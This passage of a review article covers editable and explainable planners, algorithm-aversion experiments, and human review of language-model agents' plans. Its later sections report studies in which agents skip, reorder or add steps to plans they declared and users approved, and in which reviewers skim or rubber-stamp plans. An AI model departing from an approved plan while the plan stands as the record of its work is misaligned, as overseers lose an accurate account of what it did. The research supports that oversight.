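All these methods need the user's question in a form the planner can process, and language models can now translate it. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a manager's question into a small change to the planner's mathematical model. A solver then calculates the new plan, and the language model puts the result into words.

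*OptiChat* (2025) uses a different calculation for each type of question. For a small change to an input, it can use the change in the result per unit of input, which solvers already calculate for some problems. For a large change, it updates the inputs and solves the problem again, because that rate may not hold. The rover, for example, gains a lot from a ninth unit of energy and nothing from a tenth. For a "why not?" question, it adds the user's alternative as a constraint and solves again, as Krarup and colleagues do. *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (2025) aims to go beyond simple what-if questions by measuring how much the solution changes when constraints or inputs change.

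If a system mistranslates a user's question, it can give a correct answer to a different question. Gathani (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, collected 405 what-if questions about data and had three language models build an interface for each one directly. Between 17% and 45% of the attempts produced no working interface. The working interfaces often misrepresented the question's objective (up to 77.5%) or its constraints (up to 58.2%). Gathani proposes having the model first write a structured specification, which other software then turns into an interface.

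In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) give the language model a narrower role. It identifies the type of question and the goals involved, while conventional software finds the conflicts. Before answering, the chat interface shows users how it has interpreted their question so they can catch mistakes.

They compared this chat with a menu of fixed questions. Participants had 15 minutes to work on a harder version of the family afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

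| Result | Menu (65 people) | Chat (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum score | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but chat users rated their explanations significantly more helpful. They typed fewer questions partly because they could check many goals with one message, for example by asking whether any other goal would fit. They also chose about 62% of their questions from the system's suggestions, which Fouilhé and colleagues had added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions.

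Chat users who asked more questions scored higher, but this may be because more motivated people did both. The language model correctly identified the type and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. Fouilhé and colleagues did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so translation would probably be more reliable today. They present explanations as a way to increase trust, but measured only task success and participants' opinions of the task and the tool.

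A planner can also suggest a trade-off that the user's request ruled out, such as a better trip that breaks one of the original conditions. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) includes a user study designed to test how people judge such suggestions. Participants read a traveller's profile and choose between a plan that meets the original request and one that departs from it. In half the scenarios, the second plan suits the traveller. In the other half, it is a decoy that gives up the same thing for something the traveller doesn't care about. The decoys let researchers tell whether people accept a trade-off on its merits or just because the software suggested it.

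## Whether being allowed to change an answer is enough

Someone who edits a plan and sees its new cost learns something about the planner and also gains a say in the result. Either could make them more willing to use the planner. If having a say is the reason, an editing tool could persuade operators to use a planner they understand no better than before, even a poor one.

The main evidence for this explanation comes from research on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. The participants made forecasts, not plans, and the researchers told them nothing about how the algorithm reached its answers.

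### A small say in the forecast

In the first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

Three of the four groups had to choose, before they started, whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. These three groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked, without having to choose. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits on changes to the forecasts.

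| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |

Cutting the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference (p = 0.81), although moving forecasts by 2 percentiles could do little to correct a model with an average error of 17.5. Participants with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, and those with a limit of 10 moved them by only 5.

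The timing of the choice also favours the control explanation. The promise of a little control over the model's forecasts was enough for participants to commit themselves before seeing any, so they could not yet have learned about the model by editing them.

The effect also appeared when the forecasts came from another person. In a further experiment, permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

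### What the changes did to accuracy

People who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors overall, but only because more of them used the model. A third experiment shows the effect of editing alone, because the researchers assigned each of its 818 participants a method for the first ten forecasts. Participants then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
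|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

These errors and the shares from the second experiment give a rough estimate of how much editing can worsen the model's forecasts before it outweighs the benefit of wider use. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. If permission to edit raises the model's share to 70%, the average stays below 21.5 as long as the edited forecasts have an average error below 20.3, which is almost exactly the error under free editing.

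The gain depends on the model being better than the people using it. If a planner were worse than its operators, letting them change its plans would still lead more of them to use it, and their results would get worse unless their edits fixed the plans.

Editing also improved people's opinion of the model. Of those who could edit in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. They had found out only the average error of their edited forecasts, not whether their edits had helped, so their choice may not show that they had learned how good the model was. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may have influenced people's view of the model. The people who could not edit had also made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on how well they would do without the model.

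### Adding an explanation of the model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task and varied what people knew about the model. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. About half saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's prediction.

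Letting people change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74% (p = 0.003). The graphs made little difference. The model was chosen by 64% of people who saw them and 60% of those who did not (p = 0.72).

Control clearly had an effect in this study without much help from understanding, but the study tested the role of understanding only weakly. Only 180 people made the choice, so the data are compatible with anything from the graphs lowering the share who chose the model by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 18. Participants studied the graphs before choosing, but nobody checked whether they had understood them. They also could not change an input and see how the prediction changed, as a what-if query would allow. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may work better.

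People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116 for those who didn't. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers estimate they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably.

### Influence over the inputs or the output

A dispatcher can change a planner's input by adjusting a weight, or its output by dragging a stop. An experiment with 157 students in Germany compared similar options. The students forecast a share price from four factors and could use an algorithm's forecasts instead of their own. One group could change each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5. Another could set, once, the weight the algorithm gave to one factor, market sentiment.

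| Influence over the algorithm | Chose the algorithm | Compared with no influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | – |
| Weight of one input | 58% | p = 0.144 |
| Output, up to €5 per forecast | 69% | p = 0.010 |

Only influence over the output had a significant effect. But the gap between 58% and 69% could be chance (p ≈ 0.25), so the result doesn't establish that people care about the final answer and not about the settings. The input control was also weak. Students read in the instructions that sentiment had only a moderate effect on the price, while the other three factors had a considerable one.

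*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested other kinds of influence over a model. People were more willing to use the result when they could choose the algorithm that would learn from the data, but not when they could change the inputs. Control over both the process and the output worked no better than control over one of them. This fits the finding that a limit of 2 percentiles is as attractive as a limit of 10. In both cases, people seem to want some control and gain little from having more.

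The study also tried to replicate the effect of changing the output, and succeeded only in part. The abstract of a later account, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, mentions "reproducibility challenges" alongside the partial confirmation.

Outside the laboratory, letting people influence the inputs has had more success. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm* describes an experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow the advice but became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. Revenue still did not rise, because workers on average did not follow the algorithm, according to a research summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). Their main reason was the extra work (HKUST, 2022), an objection that neither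 more control nor a better explanation would have removed.

Control over settings may also reduce the need for edits. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who could choose a forecasting model and its parameters were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. Clare made a similar prediction about the editable objective in OPS-USERS.

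Still, someone who raises the weight on market sentiment in a forecasting model is guessing how the market behaves, whereas a dispatcher who raises the weight on risk in a planner is stating what the firm wants, which they may know better than the designers do. The forecasting experiments could therefore understate the appeal of controls like the weight sliders that airline dispatchers rated highly.

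### Experiments that found little aversion

Some recent experiments have found little aversion to algorithms, even among people who cannot change the recommendations. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict students' test scores. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they could not change the recommendations, they picked the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to change them raised this by 7 percentage points.

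The changes slightly raised the average error of the predictions, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). People changed 60% of the worst recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it less than they moved the others. Yet people who could make changes were more confident in their predictions than people who could not (48 compared with 41 out of 100).

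Participants received no feedback on accuracy and had no information that the algorithm lacked, so they had little chance of spotting its worst errors. The experiment shows that control alone can increase people's confidence and their use of an algorithm while making the results worse.

In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) offer another reason why people reject algorithms. They argue that the usual experiment makes people give up a forecast they have worked on, so researchers may mistake attachment to that work for aversion to algorithms. In their own study, practitioners instead combined two ready-made forecasts and showed very limited aversion to algorithms. Explaining a forecast slightly increased its use, by a similar amount whether it came from a person or an algorithm, and trust did not affect its use.

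Attachment to finished work cannot explain the results of the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because those participants chose before making any of the forecasts that counted. They may have been attached to the prospect of using their own judgement, but that is hard to distinguish from wanting control.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

Workers who override software every day have more experience with it than people in a 20-minute experiment, and they often have information it lacks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied Alibaba Group warehouses, where workers received instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. These instructions are actual plans, unlike the forecasts above.

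Packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others could not or would not follow a complicated instruction exactly, for example when the items fitted the prescribed box in only one awkward arrangement. Overall, the departures increased packing time. In lecture slides about the study, Imdahl puts the increase at about 50% and notes that roughly three quarters of the changes were to a larger box. Some of the extra time may reflect orders that would have been slow to pack anyway.

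The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports a potential saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

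The packers overrode fewer plans because the plans suited them better. A firm that saw only the falling override rate might have mistakenly attributed it to a new explanation or greater trust.

### Managers who lowered prices

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts to maximise profit within a revenue target, and category managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Managers may spot a fashion trend before it appears in the data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adapts its prices to each market.

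Two experiments measured the financial effect of the overrides by blocking some of them. The first covered 32,000 products and blocked only overrides that the company's software predicted would do badly, which increased profits. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides of every kind, which reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. In the second experiment, the overrides that the software predicted would do well had increased profits.

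Managers had the same permission to override the algorithm in every case, but its value depended on whether they knew something useful that the algorithm did not. Huelden and colleagues propose keeping the overrides that look promising and blocking the rest. A planner could screen its operators' edits in the same way, but if the screening software relies on the same faulty model as the planner, it could block the edits that would correct the fault.

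### An experiment to separate control from understanding

Editing the electricians' routes with the re-optimise button lowered trust in the medium solver, so control cannot be the whole explanation. We also cannot tell from the experiment how much of the higher trust in the good solver came from being able to change the routes, because everyone who edited also saw how each change affected the routes' quality.

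A better test would give people both a good planner and a poor one, and would vary control and feedback separately.

| Interface | Edits change the plan that goes ahead | Shows the cost of each edit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | No | No |
| Blind editing | Yes | No |
| Trial editing | No | Yes |
| Full editing | Yes | Yes |

With blind editing, a dispatcher could move a customer to another route and send out the new plan, but would never see whether it was longer than the original. A dispatcher with trial editing could try any change and see how it affected the plan's length, but the original plan would still be the one used.

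The researchers would ask participants whether they wanted to use the planner or work by hand, both before and after they tried it. They would also test participants' understanding directly by asking them to predict how changes they had not tried would affect the cost.

If people mainly want control, blind editing should make them more willing to use both planners, including the poor one. If understanding matters more, trial editing should make them more willing to use the good planner and less willing to use the poor one, and the people who predict costs best should be best at telling the planners apart. Both explanations could be partly right, since people might try a planner because they can control it, then decide whether to keep using it based on the feedback.

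The design has two weaknesses. First, people can learn from blind editing if they can see on the map that a route has become longer, so the cost should depend on something less visible, such as energy use or risk. Second, trial editing may annoy people who find a better plan and cannot use it, which would lower their ratings for reasons unrelated to the planner. An extra group could watch a recording of someone else's edits and the resulting costs, which would give them the same information without having a plan of their own turned down.

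## Editable plans in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as a web browser, a booking service or a code editor. It writes a plan in ordinary language, shows it to the user and carries it out once the user approves. The user can rewrite any line, but usually sees no figure showing whether the change made the plan better or worse.

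### From a request to an approved plan

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, describe the "plan modes" of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. When a developer asks for a new feature, the agent reads the related files, looks for the code they depend on and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then drafts a plan that lists the files it would change and how. The developer can ask for revisions in a chat or, in some tools, edit the plan directly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code normally cannot change source files in this mode until the user approves the plan.

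After approval, the plan is part of the language model's input at each step, along with the model's previous actions and their results. The model uses this input to choose its next action.

Agents now fix bugs, build features and commit code with little human input. They have proposed more than 450,000 code changes on GitHub, according to a count cited by Felder and colleagues. Their tasks are also getting longer, so a wrong assumption in an approved plan can spoil more work.

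### No score to compare

Language-model agents usually do not score plans with a formula or rule out plans that break a constraint, as optimising planners do. A traveller can write "keep it cheap but avoid early flights", but cannot set a weight for either preference or see how much the agent would spend to avoid a 6 a.m. departure. After editing the plan, the traveller sees the new text but not a new cost.

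The plan may also be impossible to carry out. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that broke a network restriction, which another team had recorded deep in its documentation. Nothing in the plan showed that the agent had missed this restriction.

These problems are smaller when a language model only translates questions for a conventional solver, which still calculates the scores.

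### Everyday tasks with good and flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether getting involved helps people judge an agent's plans and improve its results. They recruited 347 people online to work with a simulated assistant on six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. They excluded people who failed attention checks or produced too many low-quality plans, and analysed the results of the remaining 248. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

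The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group accepted both the agent's plan and its actions. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A third supervised the plan's execution but could not edit the plan. The agent proposed an action for each step, and participants in this group could approve it, comment on it or choose a different one. The fourth group could both edit the plan and supervise its execution.

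The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that newer models have far surpassed, so its error rates are out of date. The experiment is still useful as a test of whether people notice errors in a plan that reads well.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the plan met every requirement and included all the necessary details. The agent's plans for three tasks scored 5 and the others scored 2 or 3. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

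### Trusting good and bad plans alike

For each task, participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. The last two columns show the share of participants with calibrated trust.

| Task | Perceived risk | Score of agent's plan | No plan editing | Plan editing |
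|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | 2 | 16% | 20% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | 3 | 16% | 18% |
| Book a TV repair | High | 3 | 6% | 8% |
| Set alarms | Low | 5 | 95% | 85% |
| Book return flights | Low | 5 | 86% | 86% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 5 | 81% | 80% |

The average is about 50% in both columns, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan. Participants nearly did that. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones.

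Across all the groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. He and colleagues write that people calibrated their trust when the plan was good but not when it was poor. People who trust nearly everything would produce the same pattern, because they look well calibrated whenever the plan is good.

The researchers think the plans misled people by looking plausible, with clear, numbered steps that covered most of what the user had asked for. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step. This reads well in English, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. The tutorial had explained this rule, but few people applied it.

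The measure of calibration has a weakness, however. Participants were asked about the result, but the researchers compared their answers with the quality of the written plan. Without human involvement, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. It completed the trip task correctly only 6% of the time from a plan that scored 5, yet anyone who doubted that plan was counted as miscalibrated.

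Participants also said whether they trusted the execution. About 65% had calibrated trust by this measure, with no significant difference between the groups.

Editing significantly affected trust in the plan only in the alarm task, where trust became less well calibrated. Some participants had probably damaged a perfect plan and still trusted it. The people who edited electricians' routes, by contrast, became better at telling good solvers from mediocre ones. This may be because they saw the new distance after every change, but they also judged several plans from each solver and had a much simpler goal.

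### Edits that repaired plans and edits that damaged them

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined.

Editing raised the average score of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.35, because some people split the overloaded step. It lowered the scores of the TV repair plan and all three perfect plans. The perfect plans' scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the group. Editing could not raise a perfect plan's score. Some participants found the plans far too detailed and may have deleted lines the agent needed.

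The next table shows how often the agent produced a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
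| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Plan editing significantly improved results on the currency task and worsened them on the alarm task. Supervising execution significantly helped on the trip task, where the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request and supervisors who checked its choice could override it. Editing the plan could not prevent this mistake because the plan was already correct.

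About a third of the runs that started from a perfect plan still failed. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a detail incorrectly. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

People who could edit plans also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans. In OPS-USERS, by contrast, people with checkboxes had become more confident. One participant in He and colleagues' study found the planning so challenging that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

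He et al. suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. A user who split the currency step would then see a second transaction appear.

### Planning together in Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Other systems let people return to the plan after work has begun. Designers often call this kind of collaboration co-planning. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) defines co-planning as preliminary goal-setting that developers and agents do together to establish common ground.

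*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent writes a short list of steps and assigns each one to a specialised agent. The user can edit the list or type a comment, and the lead agent then writes an updated plan. This repeats until the user presses "Accept Plan". During the work, the lead agent keeps checking whether it needs a new plan and, if it does, asks the user to approve it, so the user is protected only from changes that the agent recognises as changes of plan.

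On 162 questions that required research, files or calculations, the system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user, which was another language model with access to a human-written solution plan for each question. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agent got stuck and, in 18% of cases, gave the final answer because the agent had none. The test therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better plans.

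Twelve people also tried the system. They often edited plans to add personal preferences, which an agent cannot infer. Four said the system followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it did not incorporate their changes. One noticed that it was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets scientific researchers mix planning with execution. The agent proposes steps inside the researcher's document, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. Researchers can run one step, correct its output and revise the rest of the plan. For example, a researcher might remove irrelevant papers from the search results before the agent summarises the rest.

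Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat window; p = 0.005). Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps. The chat window had neither an editable plan nor editable results, so it is unclear which of these made Cocoa easier to steer.

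Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week in their own projects. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading.

Neither evaluation measured whether users' trust matched the quality of the plans.

### Whether people read what they approve

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they approve. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or went straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmation requests to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

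Skimming a plan can be sensible when users can check or undo the result. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, and others knew they could reverse the changes. Another, however, lost half an hour during deployment because they had skipped a section of the plan.

Engineers who used HULA, a coding system that requires approval before work starts, approved 82% of the plans it generated. They might have read every plan carefully and found most of them good, or hardly read them at all, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that the plans are good.

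People can also become less attentive as they get used to an agent. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at an industry research lab to repair faulty plans shown as diagrams of connected tasks. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it. As the sessions went on, participants trusted the automated editing features more but checked results less, and began to accept answers that looked plausible. The researchers attribute the decline in checking to fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on trust, perceived risk, time and tiredness.

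Waypoint, Felder and colleagues' own system, is designed to direct developers' attention to the parts of a plan that matter. It separates out the agent's assumptions and decisions, and developers can challenge each one or add acceptance criteria, conditions the finished software must meet. In a comparison with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers felt more in control with Waypoint and spent longer reviewing. More of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more ready to accept the agent's intended work, which is an improvement only if the plans were sound.

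### When the agent departs from the plan

Even a careful review of a plan has limited value if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents based on three language models completed every step of their own plans in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. On three sets of tasks, covering software repair, websites and a simulated household, agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On a fourth set, also involving websites, the range was 42% to 68%.

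Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. In one set of website tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Occasional departures from single steps can produce such a decline. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step as written will complete a three-step plan faithfully 51% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time.

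Oota and colleagues also built software that made the agent follow the type of plan it had chosen. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. However, the best method for the household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so following a plan may not explain the whole gain.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone changes an agent's plan. They analysed 21,120 attempts by four language models to fix bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and check the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered steps.

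They scored compliance as

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, order is the share it did in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if it adds other kinds of step. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1. Its compliance is 0.63, although it never tested anything. A user who cares most about testing would need to see the missing steps as well as the score.

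The models often departed from the plan. When the researchers deleted the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small frequently reproduced it anyway. When they moved the step after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Other models skipped steps in the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues attribute much of this to training, which gives each model its own way of working. They also suspect that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up in the text the model reads. Repeating the plan every five steps led to more successful repairs.

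Departing from the standard plan sometimes helped. Writing a test that reproduces a bug is difficult, and a faulty test could trap the agent in a cycle of failed patches. Some agents solved such problems only when they had no plan and skipped the test. But the standard plan helped overall, and agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan. A user who deletes a checking step to save time could therefore make the agent perform worse than it would without a plan.

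These plans came from the agent's designers, and no user had approved them. The models were also smaller or older than today's strongest ones, which may follow plans more closely. Still, developers should not treat an approved plan as a record of what the agent did. Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which some developers reviewed the agent's code less because they assumed it had followed the plan.

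### Which of the three tools carry over

As in other planners, users can edit a language-model agent's plan directly by rewriting, deleting or reordering steps. They can also ask the language model to make the change, but it may alter more than they intended. When He, Kim and colleagues tested model edits on 1,150 broken plans, rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps that should have stayed the same. Rewriting only the selected part left the other steps alone but often made the plan less coherent. On maths problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time with a full rewrite and 55% with a partial one.

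The editable objective has only a partial equivalent in language-model agents. Users can reword their request or add acceptance criteria like those in Waypoint. A criterion such as "the page must load within two seconds" gives the agent a target and the user something to check. But it does not specify how much extra complexity is worth adding to save another half second, the kind of trade-off that a weight controls.

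Sensitivity analysis has no established equivalent for language-model agents yet. A user could change one line of the plan, run the agent again and compare the results, but agents can behave differently even when nothing has changed. In Liu, Dehghan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini with no plan fixed 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the standard plan. Only four of these differences held up consistently in repeated runs. A user who compared just one run of each would have attributed many fixes to removing the plan when they were due to chance.

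Cocoa lets users rerun a single step, so they can see how a change affects the result before continuing. This works for a literature search, but repeating a bank transfer would send the money twice. He et al. propose that the agent first simulate the whole task, so that users can see the outcome and decide where to step in. Someone exchanging currency would then see that one of the two transactions was missing and could correct the plan before the agent carried it out.
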